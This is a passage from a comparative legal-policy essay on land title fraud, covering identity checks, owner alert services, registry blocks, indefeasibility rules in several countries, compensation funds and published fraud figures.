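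When New Zealand moved its register online in 2003, conveyancers could complete most routine transfers without registry staff, but they had to certify that they had taken reasonable steps to confirm their client's identity. Thomas and colleagues rated this system less secure than the one Australia was planning, in which staff would still process each document. Their ranking is a reasoned opinion and not a finding about losses, because they wrote before the Australian system opened and judged both systems mainly from the rules and three court or fraud cases.

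An Australian conveyancer who checks identity in a meeting that follows ARNECC's standard is automatically treated as having taken reasonable steps to verify it. ARNECC's *Digital ID Providers* (2025) lets conveyancers use a digital identity service instead, but leaves them to judge whether it is enough. Some will prefer the meeting for its legal certainty, even where a chip reader would be better at detecting a forgery. Allens' *Legislating the future of identity verification* (April 2026) gave 30 November 2026 as the date from which private firms could apply to join the government's digital identity system, so this choice may become more common.

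In Germany, France and other civil-law countries, a land sale goes through a different kind of notary from Virginia's, a trained lawyer who holds a public office, identifies the parties, handles the deed and is supposed to be neutral between buyer and seller. This removes some of the incentive to please the client, and the registry accepts the word of far fewer people. But the notary still has to look at a passport, and is no better able than a conveyancer to tell which of several people named John Smith owns the house.

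Checks need not be weaker for people who apply without a professional. In Western Australia, they have their identity verified at a post office for A$49 and submit a sworn declaration, according to Landgate's *VOI-02 Western Australian Registrar and Commissioner of Titles Joint Practice*. They can't do this from overseas. Since February 2025, people whose only evidence is in the category that includes declarations of identity can't represent themselves, according to Landgate's *Changes to verification of identity process for self-represented parties*. These limits shut out absent "owners" like those in the Perth frauds.

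A post office clerk may be as good as a conveyancer at comparing a face with a passport, but the clerk sees each customer for only a few minutes and won't drive past the accountant's office to check on it. A fully online application would remove even the clerk's check and rely on the applicant's login and on how somebody first set it up. So for direct applications, the registry has to do what a suspicious lawyer would do and ask the owner before it changes the entry. It doesn't need a lawyer's instincts for this, because it already has the owner's name and usually an address that the applicant didn't supply.

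## Warning the owner before the record changes

A warning helps only while somebody can still stop the fraud. In an English sale, the buyer's conveyancer searches the register first and applies to change it only after the buyer has paid. If the owner hears of a bogus sale before the payment, a phone call can save both the house and the buyer's money. If the warning comes after the payment but before the register changes, the registrar can still refuse the application, but the impostor may have left with the money. Once the register has changed, the owner has to try to get the house back.

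### Alerts by email

HM Land Registry's free email service, Property Alert, can warn an owner at either of the first two points. When someone makes an official search to prepare a sale, mortgage or lease, HM Land Registry sends a search alert that names the solicitor or lender involved. Buyers and lenders usually search before they pay, so an owner who phones that firm at once may prevent both the payment and the registration. The registry sends an application alert when it receives a request to change the register, by which time the buyer or lender has normally paid.

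The owners of the £360,000 bungalow learned from an alert that someone had applied to transfer it. According to HM Land Registry, they went to the property, found the locks changed and a For Sale sign up, and told the registry in time. The sign suggests that the fraudster or an accomplice planned to become the registered owner and then sell to an honest buyer. If so, the alert came before any such buyer had paid.

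HM Land Registry's *Property Alert* gives the example of a Mr Mills, who lived overseas and rented out his house in England. An alert told him that someone had applied to register a mortgage of more than £300,000 on it. He called the registry's fraud line, and the registry refused to register the mortgage. His contact details on the register were out of date, so a letter might never have reached him. If there was a real lender and it had paid out before registration, as is usual, it now had no security for the loan.

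The registry warns that signing up "won't automatically stop fraud". The owner has to read the email, recognize the problem and call. Many applications go through within a week, so an owner who ignores email during a two-week holiday could return to find a new entry in the register.

Western Australia's TitleWatch, a paid 12-month subscription, can give an earlier warning. Landgate's *Keep track of your title* explains that conveyancers use an electronic notice to tell the water company, the tax office and the local council about a coming sale. TitleWatch checks for these notices twice a day and emails the subscriber, often before the buyer pays. It misses sales in which the parties contact these bodies manually, as people without a conveyancer often do.

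British Columbia is piloting alerts for owners whose identity it has verified. Owners can sign in to BC Property Connect with the account attached to their BC Services Card, a provincial identity card, and then link the account to their property. LTSA's *Property Alerts* says the owner gets a notice when someone submits a change to the title, but the notice does not prevent the change. The warning therefore comes before registration, but whether it comes before payment depends on when the lawyers release the money. LTSA's *Stay informed with BC Property Connect* claims too much when it tells owners that "nothing can happen to your property without you knowing about it first". The pilot also allowed only one property per account, which was awkward for landlords, though a change was due in late 2026.

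American county alerts usually come last. Flathead County's *What Is Document Alert?*, from Montana, says that the service notifies people after the office has recorded a document and does not stop anyone from filing one. When an impostor sells a house, the buyer pays at the closing, before the deed reaches the recorder, so the alert comes too late to protect the buyer's money. It can still help if a thief first records a forged deed to himself and later borrows against the house. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *County recorders* (2025) points out that without an alert, the owner may not learn of the deed until a foreclosure notice arrives months or years later.

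A late alert does less damage in Richmond than in Leeds, because Ruth would still own her Richmond house. But the Cook County Clerk's *Property Fraud Unit*, from Illinois, warns that owners may be unable to sell or borrow until a court has cleared the record.

### Letters to the old address

Whenever an owner asks to change their contact address, HM Land Registry writes to the old one to make it harder for a thief to redirect warnings to himself (*Updating registered owners' contact address*, 2025). This check can happen long before anyone pays for the house or applies to register a sale.

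The form also asks for a recent photograph, every address of the past five years, and a copy of either a passport or driving license or two household documents, such as a utility bill. Because the registry accepts copies, a $15 picture of a passport might be enough. The letter is a better safeguard because it goes to an address that the applicant did not choose.

A warning letter fails if the fraudster controls the address on the register. If that address is a rented house, the tenant may open the owner's mail, and thieves appear to have intercepted Roger Mildenhall's mail in South Africa. An owner can list three addresses, including email addresses, which makes it harder to block every message. But a successful change of address deletes all the old ones, so the letter may be the last warning that reaches the real owner. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 55* says the registry does not routinely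 ask for evidence of identity when a conveyancer submits the change, which helps an impostor who has already deceived a conveyancer.

### Blocking a sale in advance

Owners in England who don't want to depend on noticing an email can apply for a Form LL restriction, which HM Land Registry's *Protecting your property from fraud* (2022) describes as a counter-fraud measure. Once this entry is in the register, the registrar won't register a sale, lease or mortgage by the owner until a conveyancer certifies that the person who signed is the registered owner. The restriction costs £40 for people who live in the property and nothing for those who live elsewhere.

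The buyer's conveyancer can see the restriction during the first search and insist on the certificate before the buyer pays. If the conveyancer overlooks it, the registrar will still refuse an application that lacks the certificate. But the certificate depends on how well a conveyancer checks the person claiming to be the owner, and the impostor in Surrey, British Columbia, had convincing cards to show at a meeting. HM Land Registry says only that the restriction may deter a fraudster.

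Honest sellers also need the certificate. In June 2025, one asked on the registry's help forum whether a cheaper conveyancer could provide it. The reply was that the seller's main conveyancer would have to decide (HM Land Registry, 2025).

Western Australia offers a much stronger block, a caveat that owners place on their own land. Landgate's *Landowners caveat* explains that it stops transfers, mortgages and leases until all the owners come in person to remove it, at the same time, at one office in Midland, near Perth, with original identity documents. Nobody can remove it under a power of attorney. A caveat on Mildenhall's house would have forced the thieves, who relied on emails and forged papers, to send somebody to that office. It would also have forced Mildenhall to fly in from Cape Town when he wanted to sell. Where land has several owners, any one of them can keep the block in place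 by staying away. The caveat doesn't stop a lender from selling after a default, or a council from selling for unpaid rates.

In British Columbia, the law firm EKB's *Monitoring Service Could Help Property Owners Protect Themselves Against Title Fraud* recommends that owners without a mortgage apply for a duplicate certificate of title, because the land title office should then refuse to register a transfer or mortgage until it gets the certificate back. Queensland and New South Wales removed this obstacle when they abolished certificates, but in British Columbia owners choose whether to have it. Replacing a lost certificate is slow and expensive, and EKB notes that fraudsters have occasionally succeeded despite this protection.

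### Twenty days to object

In the Czech Republic, when someone applies to change or delete an owner's rights, the land office notifies that owner through a monitoring service, an official electronic mailbox or recorded delivery. It waits 20 days after sending the notice before deciding on the application, according to *Registration into the Cadastre of Real Estate* by ČÚZK, the national land office. The delay, meant to protect owners, makes an entry take at least three weeks, according to *Katastr nemovitosti*, a leaflet from the Czech ombudsman, the Public Defender of Rights.

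Owners used to hear from the office only after they had lost their property. ULC's *Transfers of property to be notified* (2008) describes the justice ministry's plan to change this. At that stage, the plan would have given owners eight days to appeal to a court.

Czech buyers usually leave the price with a bank, lawyer or notary until the land office has registered them as owners. An objection made in time can therefore save the buyer's money as well as the owner's house. Delaying registration to allow objections would do less good in England, where the seller has the money before the registry receives the application, and it would slow down the many applications that now take less than a week.

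The 20 days start when the office sends the notice, and the entry can go ahead even if the owner doesn't reply. An owner who spends a month in hospital may miss the chance to object. Nobody can appeal against the office's decision to allow the entry, so the owner has to bring a court claim over the property itself. If the office instead waited for the owner to agree, one lost letter might hold up an honest sale indefinitely.

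### Who gets the warning

HM Land Registry had more than 900,000 active Property Alert accounts and more than 27 million titles at the end of March 2026. That is about one account for every 30 titles, but the ratio is only a rough guide to how many titles have an alert, because one account can monitor up to ten properties and several people can monitor the same one.

If about one in 30 properties had an alert, and those properties were no likelier than others to attract fraud, alerts would have covered only about two of the 63 frauds that HM Land Registry stopped in 2025–26. The true number may be higher, because landlords and other absent owners have more reason to sign up. The number of accounts grew by about 115,000 (14.6%) that year. At 115,000 a year, the service would need more than a century to have one account for every two titles. Property Reporter's *HM Land Registry property alerts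 reach nearly 860,000* (2025) reports that new sign-ups peaked at 178,086 in 2022 and fell to just over 100,000 in each of the next two years.

Automatic notices reach people who have never heard of the service. California has let every county send them since 2010, but in 2025 the state's real estate department listed only six that did, omitting Orange County, which was already mailing notices in 2021. A new law requires every county to have a program by 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *Government Code section 27297.7* requires the recorder to send the notice within 30 days of recording a deed or mortgage, to the tax-bill address on file before the recording. Orange County's letters go out within a few days, according to its Clerk-Recorder's *Clerk-Recorder to Continue Mailing Real Property Fraud Prevention Courtesy Notices* (2021). Speed matters because a thief with a recorded deed could get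 a loan within a month.

The California law excuses counties from liability if they fail to send a notice, and lets the recorder throw away letters that come back undelivered. That seems a waste, because a returned letter shows that the warning did not reach the owner.

The owners fraudsters prefer are often the hardest to reach. The Cook County Clerk says fraudsters often target mortgage-free homes owned by elderly people who may have no heirs. Some of these owners will never open an online account, though in England a relative can set up an alert for them. After an owner dies, executors can't use HM Land Registry's form to update the address. They can apply for a Form LL restriction, but they have to send a copy of the probate, the court's confirmation of their authority, which takes time to get.

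Addresses also go out of date. Owners need to tell HM Land Registry when they move, even if they have told the local council. Czech owners who appear in the population register don't have to report a new address to the land office, so automatic notices are more likely to reach them.

Someone who breaks into the owner's email account can delete an alert before the owner sees it. HM Land Registry makes Property Alert users solely responsible for the security of their accounts. It also doesn't let them change their email address, so people who get a new one have to register again, and some will forget. Sending both an email and a letter is safer than sending only one, because a thief would have to intercept both.

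Nearly all warnings concern honest transactions. Madera County, California, tells recipients that refinancing, adding a relative to the title or moving a house into a family trust will trigger a letter. These false alarms are less of a problem than false alarms from a forgery detector, because most homeowners get a notice only every few years and know whether they are selling. Landlords with many properties are more likely to stop reading the notices.

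### What a public register tells an impostor

A registry must record who owns each property to warn the right person, but if the record is public, impostors can use it to choose their targets. In ALTA's 2024 survey, title companies generally said attempted owner impersonation was more common in counties where anyone can read land records online for free than in counties that require an account. This is weak evidence that free access causes fraud, because the companies gave impressions rather than counts, and counties with free online records may differ in other ways, such as having more vacant land or more valuable property.

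Still, the targets fit what a thief could learn from public records. Among companies that had seen attempts, 85% called them at least somewhat common on vacant land, compared with 12% for owners' main homes, and 84% said the lack of a mortgage was a common warning sign. LTSA's *Recent Mortgage Fraud Activity in BC* describes a similar pattern in British Columbia, where impostors seemed to concentrate on South Asian owners in and around Surrey whose homes had no mortgage or only a small, old one. A property's title shows whether there is a mortgage, and the owner's name may hint at ethnicity.

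Alert services can make this worse. When Maricopa County, Arizona, launched one in 2023, it matched only first and last names and let anyone track anyone else's. The Arizona Daily Independent quoted a security specialist who feared that criminals would use it to learn when an owner had paid off a loan. Property Alert has the same weakness, since people can monitor houses they don't own and be alerted when a mortgage ends.

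Closing the register would hurt the people it protects. Daniel's conveyancer needs it to find out who owns the house in Leeds, and HM Land Registry (2025) advises tenants to check it before paying a deposit to someone who may not be the owner. Requiring an account, as some American counties do, keeps the records available and can create a record of who viewed them. HM Land Registry's terms for Property Alert provide some of this accountability by allowing the registry to tell people who ask which users are monitoring a particular title.

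## Who loses when a forgery is registered

Sometimes every check and warning fails and the registrar enters a forgery. Suppose an impostor posing as Ruth sells her house for its full value, 500,000 in local currency, to Daniel, who is honest. Daniel puts in 100,000 of savings and borrows 400,000 from a lender, which takes a mortgage on the house. By the time Ruth finds out, the impostor has disappeared with the 500,000. The law then has to decide who gets the house and who else bears the loss.

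Ruth may find out even later, after Daniel has sold the house to Priya, another honest buyer, for 500,000 and repaid his lender. Several countries treat Priya better than Daniel.

Indefeasibility is the rule that a registered title stands even if someone forged the document behind it. Immediate indefeasibility protects Daniel as soon as the registrar enters his name, while deferred indefeasibility protects only a later honest buyer such as Priya. American law generally protects neither. In England and Wales, a court or the registrar can correct the register, and the registry compensates whoever ends up without the house. The table assumes nobody recovers anything from the impostor.

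| Rule | House, if Daniel still has it | Who bears the loss | House, after resale to Priya | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Void deed (most of the United States) | Ruth | Daniel or his lender, or their title insurers | Ruth | Priya, or her title insurer |
| Immediate indefeasibility (Australia, New Zealand) | Daniel | Ruth, then the state if her claim succeeds | Priya | Ruth, then the state if her claim succeeds |
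| Deferred indefeasibility (Ontario, Malaysia since 2010) | Ruth | Daniel or his lender, then the state in some cases | Priya | Ruth, then the state if it has a fund |
| Correction with compensation (England and Wales) | Probably Ruth | The land registry | Unsettled | The land registry |

### A void deed in Richmond

In most of the United States, a forged deed is void, as in *Faison v Lewis*, so Ruth keeps the house free of the mortgage. Daniel loses his 100,000 and usually still owes the lender 400,000, because he promised to repay the loan whether or not the mortgage was valid.

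The lender's title insurer may pay the lender and then take over the lender's claim against Daniel. If he declined an owner's policy at closing, he could lose as much as the price of the house.

Priya is no better off if she has bought the house from Daniel, because he never owned it. Ruth can take it back, and Priya or her insurer bears the loss. Daniel keeps Priya's money unless he guaranteed in the deed that he owned the house, as many American sellers do, in which case Priya can sue him. How much Daniel loses may depend on whether Ruth notices before or after he sells.

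Ruth still has to pay for a lawsuit to clear the record, and an ordinary owner's title policy doesn't cover a forgery committed ten years after she bought the house. A fuller policy covers forgery after purchase. In the American Land Title Association's 2024 survey, title companies said that on average 42% of their customers bought it. That figure is an average of the companies' answers, not a share of all policies sold, but it suggests that many owners would have to pay their own lawyers.

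### Immediate indefeasibility

The leading case on immediate indefeasibility is *Frazer v Walker* (1967), which the Privy Council in London decided on appeal from New Zealand. A wife had forged her husband's signature on a mortgage of the home they owned together. When she didn't repay the loan, the lenders sold the house to Walker, and the husband tried to get it back. The judges could have protected Walker simply as a later honest buyer, but they also held that registration had made the lenders' own mortgage valid despite the forgery.

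Australia's High Court took the same view in *Breskvar v Wall* (1971). The Breskvars had signed a transfer as security for a loan and left the buyer's name blank. The lender filled in his grandson's name and registered the transfer, which was void under Queensland law because of the blank. The court held that the grandson still became the owner on registration, though he could not keep the land against the Breskvars because of the fraud. But an honest company had already agreed to buy the land from him, and its claim came ahead of the Breskvars' claim.

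Under this rule, Daniel keeps the house and owes the 400,000 he expected to owe. Ruth loses a house worth 500,000. If Daniel has sold the house to Priya, she keeps it for the same reason he could have kept it.

Daniel would lose this protection if he had been dishonest, but not if he had merely been careless. Skead and Carruthers, in *Fraud Against the Registrar*, quote a 1905 decision that still sets the test. A buyer keeps the protection even if more inquiries might have uncovered the fraud, but may lose it if he became suspicious and stopped asking "for fear of learning the truth."

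Lenders can also lose protection by lying to the registrar. In a Victorian case from 1984 that Skead and Carruthers describe, a finance company held a mortgage on Mrs De Jager's home with her forged signature. The company didn't know about the forgery, but an employee knew that the witness had not seen her sign, and the company registered the mortgage anyway. The court treated this as fraud, so the lender lost its protection.

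The states differ on whether honest people who pay nothing can keep the property. If the impostor gives Ruth's house to an unsuspecting niece, Ruth can generally recover it in Victoria, but according to Carruthers, the niece can keep it in New South Wales and Queensland.

Ruth then has to claim money. In New South Wales, the Northern Territory, Queensland and Victoria, she can claim directly from the state. In the other four jurisdictions, including Western Australia, she must usually pursue the person responsible first, unless that person is dead, bankrupt or can't be found in the jurisdiction, or she has tried and can't recover her loss. Thieves who work from abroad, like those in the Perth frauds, would often meet one of these conditions. Most jurisdictions have abolished the assurance fund, which was public money set aside for such claims, and pay from general revenue. Carruthers considers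 most of the compensation provisions poorly drafted, which is worrying because Ruth has nothing else to rely on.

### Malaysia changes its mind

Malaysia's highest court adopted immediate indefeasibility and later rejected it, though the statute did not change. In *Adorna Properties v Boonsom Boonyanit* (2000), a fraudster had forged a landowner's signature and transferred her land in Penang to a company. The court let the company keep the land, as Norzaiham Nazley recounts in an article on Malaysian land registration.

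Malaysia's National Land Code lets an owner set aside a title obtained by forgery but makes an exception for honest buyers. The court read the exception as covering a buyer who took the land directly from the forger. The country had no state compensation scheme, so the owner bore the loss unless she could recover it from someone involved.

In *Tan Ying Hong v Tan Sian San* (2010), the court decided that the exception covers only later buyers, and overruled *Adorna*. Somebody had used a forged power of attorney to mortgage Tan's land to a bank, and the bank lost its mortgage. So Daniel would have kept a house in Penang in 2005 but had to give it back in 2015, while Priya would have kept it in either year.

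Chief Justice Zaki Azmi thought the rule that favored buyers encouraged forgery. He wrote in the 2010 case that unscrupulous people were known to have exploited the earlier ruling to transfer land to themselves. He was well placed to judge, but no count of cases supports his impression. Testing it would require forgery figures from before 2000, from the nine years the rule was in force, and from after 2010, with some allowance for changes in how land offices checked applications.

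Fraud continued after the reversal. Norzaiham Nazley cites nearly 500 land swindles in recent years and says most victims had not verified their documents or checked ownership at the land office. Neither version of the rule does much to help people who pay without checking the register.

The land office's procedures may matter as much as the rule on who bears the loss. Tang and Loh (2011) argue in *A law which favours forgers*, an article on land fraud in Singapore and Malaysia, that procedures for witnessing documents, issuing replacement certificates and identifying sellers are crucial to preventing fraud.

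### The lender's place in line

Under deferred indefeasibility Ruth recovers her house from Daniel, but it may still carry his mortgage. The lender took the mortgage from Daniel and not from the impostor, so it can argue that it is the next honest party in line, like Priya. If a court accepts this, Ruth gets back a house worth 500,000 with a 400,000 mortgage on it, for a loan she never took out.

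This nearly happened to Paul Reviczky, an 88-year-old Toronto landlord. In 2006 a fraudster forged a power of attorney in favor of a nonexistent grandson and used it to sell one of Reviczky's houses for C$450,000. The honest buyer had borrowed C$300,000 from HSBC, according to the judgment. Reviczky learned of the sale when he found an electricity bill in a stranger's name at the house. Aaron (2008), a Toronto lawyer, reports in the newspaper column *House fraud decision rocks industry* that a court returned the house to him in June 2007 but left the bank's mortgage in place. Reviczky had to go back to court to remove it. The process took about 18 months and cost more than C$30,000 in legal fees.

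HSBC argued that it had dealt with the buyer, not the fraudster. The judge considered whether the bank had an opportunity to avoid the fraud. According to the sale agreement, somebody was signing for the owner, Reviczky, under a power of attorney, but neither the bank nor its lawyer asked to see that document. If they had, they would have found that it had only one witness, although Ontario law required two for a power of attorney meant to remain valid if he lost his mental capacity. The judge thought a few questions would probably have made the fraudster give up.

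He was following *Lawrence v Wright*, which Ontario's Court of Appeal had decided earlier that year. In 2005 the same court had upheld a ruling that a fraudulently signed mortgage bound an innocent homeowner once it was registered, according to Law Times' *Court looking for middle ground in Lawrence*. That November, an impostor sold Susan Lawrence's Toronto house for C$318,000 to an accomplice calling himself Thomas Wright, who mortgaged it to Maple Trust.

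Law Times' *Ruling returns title on home to fraud victim* reports that Maple Trust's lawyer wanted titles to become valid on registration, and warned that the approach favored by the homeowner, Lawrence, would halt real estate transactions. The court chose deferred indefeasibility, as the provincial government had urged. *Land Fraud #2* (2007), a law firm's blog post, says a five-judge panel overruled the 2005 decision. Maple Trust lost its mortgage because, unlike Lawrence, it had a chance to discover the fraud.

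By then the province had amended its statute, but the new provisions didn't apply retroactively to either fraud. Under Ontario's *Land Titles Act* (1990), registration does not make a fraudulent instrument effective if it was registered on or after 19 October 2006. Fraudulent instruments include transfers by forgers or impostors and documents signed under forged powers of attorney. Honest documents registered afterward remain valid.

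In the example, the transfer from the impostor to Daniel is void, and a later transfer from Daniel to Priya stands. The mortgage is a harder case. Daniel signed it honestly, so on a literal reading it is not a fraudulent instrument, and Ruth would get her house back with the debt attached. But a court that followed the Reviczky judgment would remove the mortgage if the lender could have avoided the fraud.

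The courts have been firmer when the forger takes out the mortgage herself. Aaron (2026), in *Family saga highlights why title insurance is a must*, describes a woman who forged her parents' signatures in November 2022 and put their Toronto home in her own name. Within days she borrowed C$760,000 against it from a company that advertised a four-hour turnaround. Her parents found out in early 2024, when a property tax bill arrived in her name. The court returned the house to them free of the mortgage, left the lender with the loss and ordered their daughter to pay C$150,000 in punitive damages. An appeal court upheld the decision in March 2026.

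The 2006 amendments don't help every victim of fraud. Pallett Valo's *Court Of Appeal Holds Mortgage Not Fraudulent Despite Misappropriated Corporate Authority* (2024) explains a dispute over a house that a man named Froom owned through a company. His former wife filed a notice naming herself the sole director and then mortgaged the house. The court let the mortgage stand because, whether or not she was entitled to do so, she had signed in her own name for a company that really owned the house. It agreed with an earlier judge that forgery concerns "authenticity, not truth". In *Transfer by corporate property owner not a fraudulent instrument*, a lawyers' note on a later case, a buyer who purchased from a company also kept the title. A fraudulent transaction may therefore be more likely to stand if the fraudster first gets a false entry into the company filings than if they forge a signature.

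### Who can claim from Ontario's fund

Ontario still has a separate assurance fund. Under section 57 of the Ontario Act, anyone claiming over a fraudulent registration must have taken the care officials specify, must have failed to recover the loss elsewhere, and must apply within six years. Section 59 excludes people who colluded in the fraud or whose own neglect substantially contributed to their loss. Since October 2006 it has also excluded insurers trying to recover what they paid to a policyholder.

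Ontario's *R.R.O. 1990, Reg. 690* (1990) lets homeowners and honest home buyers claim compensation without first trying to recover the money from everyone else, once a court or the province's Director of Titles has corrected the register. This exemption doesn't apply if an insurer will cover any part of the loss. Daniel could use it only if he had no title insurance for the purchase, and he would still have to show that he had been careful.

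Lenders could also claim until 28 August 2026, when Ontario's *O. Reg. 296/26* came into force. It adds lenders' claims for losses from fraudulent instruments to those section 59 excludes, unless the lender had already applied. A lender that loses its mortgage because of a forgery now has to recover the money from the borrower, an insurer or a careless professional, or bear the loss itself. Lenders can still claim for losses caused by an official's mistake in the register.

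Some public money may still reach lenders indirectly. If Daniel gets 500,000 from the fund for the lost house, he can use 400,000 of it to repay his loan. When the borrower is an impostor, as in Lawrence's case, there is no honest borrower to repay the loan, so the lender gets no money this way.

The Reviczky dispute involved a similar detour. HSBC's title insurer had repaid the bank and could not claim from the fund. But if the court had upheld the mortgage, Reviczky would have had to pay off the loan with money he claimed from the fund, and the insurer would have got its money back. Aaron calls this a loophole. The new regulation gives lenders a similar reason to fight the owner in court, because a lender can't claim from the fund if its mortgage fails.

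The regulation also excludes some lenders that had no chance to check anybody. Suppose Ruth did have a mortgage, and a forger registered a document stating that she had repaid it. Ontario treats a forged discharge as a fraudulent instrument. If an honest buyer then registered a purchase and the old lender lost its security, the lender apparently couldn't claim, although it had never dealt with the forger. Excluding that lender is harder to justify than excluding a company that lent C$760,000 within days of a forged transfer.

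### Correction and compensation in England

In Leeds, Ruth can ask the registrar or a court to put her name back on the register. But the Land Registration Act 2002 gives some protection to a registered owner in possession, so if Daniel has moved in, she can recover the house only if he contributed to the mistake through fraud or carelessness, or if it would be unjust to leave him as the owner. Judges therefore have to weigh Ruth's claim against Daniel's, which an Australian court would mostly not need to do.

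Under the decisions that Carruthers reviewed in 2015, Ruth would most likely get the house back, perhaps even after a resale. One English scholar called those decisions "disastrous for the integrity of the statute". The case law conflicted, though, so neither Priya nor Ruth could be sure of winning.

Whoever loses the house can claim compensation from HM Land Registry. If Ruth gets the house back, the registry would remove Daniel's title and the lender's mortgage from the register, and compensation of £500,000 would cover both the loan and Daniel's savings. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *Swift 1st v Chief Land Registrar* (2015) that even a lender relying on a forged mortgage could be compensated after the registry removed it.

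The compensation depends on who loses the house. Suppose its value rises to 600,000 before anyone notices the fraud. If the register then changes back to Ruth, Daniel's compensation under the 2002 Act is based on the title's value just before the correction, which is 600,000. If Daniel keeps the house, Ruth's compensation is based on its value at the date of the mistake, so she gets 500,000 plus interest, which may not be enough to buy a similar house.

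Compensation is also reduced if the claimant's own carelessness caused part of the loss, and refused if it caused all of it. A lender that ignored an obvious problem with the seller's documents could recover less than one that had asked about it.

### Giving lenders a reason to check

An impostor can pose as Ruth and borrow 400,000 against her house instead of selling it. Under immediate indefeasibility, she would still own the house, but the lender could sell it if nobody repaid the loan.

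In Australia, lenders have had to take reasonable steps to verify a borrower's identity in Queensland since 2005, New South Wales since 2011 and Victoria since 2014. If a lender skipped those steps and the mortgage turns out to be forged, Queensland denies the lender an indefeasible title, and the registrar in New South Wales or Victoria may cancel the mortgage. According to Carruthers, none of the three states compensates a lender for a loss caused by its own failure to check.

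These rules wouldn't help Ruth in the original example. Daniel's lender checked his identity, and both that and his signature on the mortgage were genuine. The forged signature was on the transfer, and the lender wasn't responsible for verifying the seller. The Ontario judge's test does cover the seller, because it depends on whether the lender could have avoided the fraud at any point in the deal. It protects owners better, but lenders have more trouble planning for it because a judge decides afterward which questions they should have asked.

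A duty to take reasonable steps also doesn't protect Ruth from a forgery that fools a careful lender. If the lender followed the standard procedure and the impostor passed, the mortgage stands and she has to claim compensation from the state. As forged licenses and faces improve, more impostors may pass, shifting losses from lenders to taxpayers even though the lenders follow the rules. The registrar can tighten the standard, but probably only after some frauds have succeeded.

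Under Ontario's regulation, by contrast, a careful lender now gets no more from the fund than a careless one. Care may still help it keep its mortgage in a case like Daniel's, which gives it a reason to do more than the official minimum, such as calling the registered owner at a number found independently. Large lenders can absorb a loss of 400,000 and pass on the cost in slightly higher interest rates, but a person who has lent their retirement savings to one borrower can't, and might reasonably ask why the fund excludes them.

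Title insurance can weaken these incentives or strengthen them. An insured lender has less to lose from a forged signature, but its insurer has more to lose and can refuse to cover a sale until somebody reaches the owner. The insurer also sees many more transactions than a small lender does. But if the premium doesn't depend on how carefully a closing agent checks, the agent has little financial reason to spend another hour making calls.

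### Do strong registers favor forgers?

Immediate indefeasibility may encourage forgery because it lets an impostor give Daniel good title to Ruth's house. Daniel and his lender have little reason to check who the seller is, since both are safe once the registrar enters them. If the deed were void even after registration, they could lose their money, so they would take more care before paying. Under immediate indefeasibility, Ruth carries the risk, though she usually knows nothing about the sale and can't prevent it.

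This is a good argument about who should check, but it may overstate how much the rule affects the forger. The impostor cares about being paid and is gone before any court decides who owns the house. American law has always treated forged deeds as void, yet impostors still find buyers, partly because buyers don't expect fraud and lenders have insurance. The rule deters impostors only if it leads someone in the transaction to check the seller more thoroughly.

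One reply is that the law can let Priya keep the house, so that buyers can go on trusting the register, and still make a careless lender or conveyancer bear the loss. The state would pay Ruth her 500,000 at once, then recover what it can from whoever let the impostor through. It would refuse compensation to anyone who could have stopped the fraud. Ontario's statute already lets the fund take over a claimant's right to sue after paying. That right is worth little against an impostor who has vanished, but a conveyancer usually has professional insurance.

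The reply works better for Priya than for Daniel. She bought from the person who really was on the register and had no way to discover the forgery. Daniel, or the people working for him, at least dealt with the impostor's side. Deferred indefeasibility therefore protects Priya but not Daniel. Since later buyers lose nothing under this rule, the need to keep the register reliable doesn't by itself justify protecting Daniel too. The case for protecting him is that he may have done everything a sensible buyer could and still lose his savings, unless a fund or an insurer pays him.

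Money is also a poor substitute for a home. In *Lawrence*, the Court of Appeal reasoned that one property is not interchangeable with another. If Ruth has lived in the house for thirty years, 500,000 does not replace it, and a claim against the state takes time. If the house is an empty rental she has never lived in and Daniel has moved his children into it, he may be the more sympathetic party. England's rule can take account of these differences, but this requires a lawsuit whose result neither of them can predict.

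## What land fraud figures show in different countries

Disputes like the one between Ruth and Daniel seem to be rare where the state compensates the loser and publishes the amount it pays. HM Land Registry paid five claims for fraud and forgery in 2025–26, when it received 4.6 million applications to change the register. The claims cost £932,886, or about 20 pence per application.

The table collects the most useful figures published in other countries. The figures are hard to rank because hardly any two rows count the same thing, so the last column gives the main problem with each one. Rates are per 100,000 of the items in the denominator column.

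| Place | System | Period | What the count covers | Count | Denominator | Rate | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Title registration | 2024–25 | Fraudulent applications the registry stopped | 86 | 4,429,092 applications | 1.9 | Omits frauds that succeeded |
| England and Wales | Title registration | 2025–26 | Fraudulent registrations the registry stopped | 63 | 4,615,622 applications | 1.4 | Omits frauds that succeeded |
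| England and Wales | Title registration | 2025–26 | "Property hijacking" attempts | 55 | 4,615,622 applications | 1.2 | Probably overlaps with the 63 |
| England and Wales | Title registration | 2024–25 | Fraud claims paid (£398,964) | 4 | 4,429,092 applications | 0.09 | Frauds may date from earlier years |
| England and Wales | Title registration | 2025–26 | Fraud claims paid (£932,886) | 5 | 4,615,622 applications | 0.11 | Frauds may date from earlier years |
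| England and Wales | Title registration | 2022–26 | Fraud claims paid (£5.3 million) | 44 | 18.2 million applications | 0.24 | Frauds may date from earlier years |
| British Columbia | Torrens | 20 years to 2021 | Fraud claims paid | 7 | Over 16 million transactions | 0.04 | "Transaction" seems broader than an English application |
| British Columbia | Torrens | 18 years to 2008 | Fraud claims paid | 16 | 15 million transactions | 0.11 | Overlaps with the row above |
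| Western Australia | Torrens | 5 years to August 2014 | Reported frauds, 2 successful and 5 attempted | 7 | None given | None | Mixes losses with failed attempts |
| New South Wales | Torrens | 2013 to about 2018 | Money paid for fraud | A$7.3 million | None given | None | No number of cases |
| Ontario | Mostly title registration | 2005 to April 2012 | Claims paid, all types (C$6.7 million) | 76 | None given | None | Includes official errors |
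| United States | Mostly deed recording | 2023 | Title companies that saw an impersonation attempt | 28% | Up to 783 companies | None | Counts companies, not frauds |
| United States | Mostly deed recording | 2025 | Title companies that saw an impersonation attempt | 59% | Up to 245 companies | None | Smaller, different sample |
| United States | Mostly deed recording | 2025 | Real estate fraud complaints to the FBI | 12,368 | None given | None | Forged deeds not separated |

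### Applications stopped in England and Wales

The 86 fraudulent applications that HM Land Registry cites for 2024–25 as evidence that property fraud is rare appear to be only the ones its staff stopped. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24* (2024) puts the number of fraudulent registrations prevented since 2009 at 583, and its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025) puts it at 669, an increase of 86. If the 86 are only the stopped applications, the rate of 1.9 per 100,000 leaves out every forgery that got onto the register.

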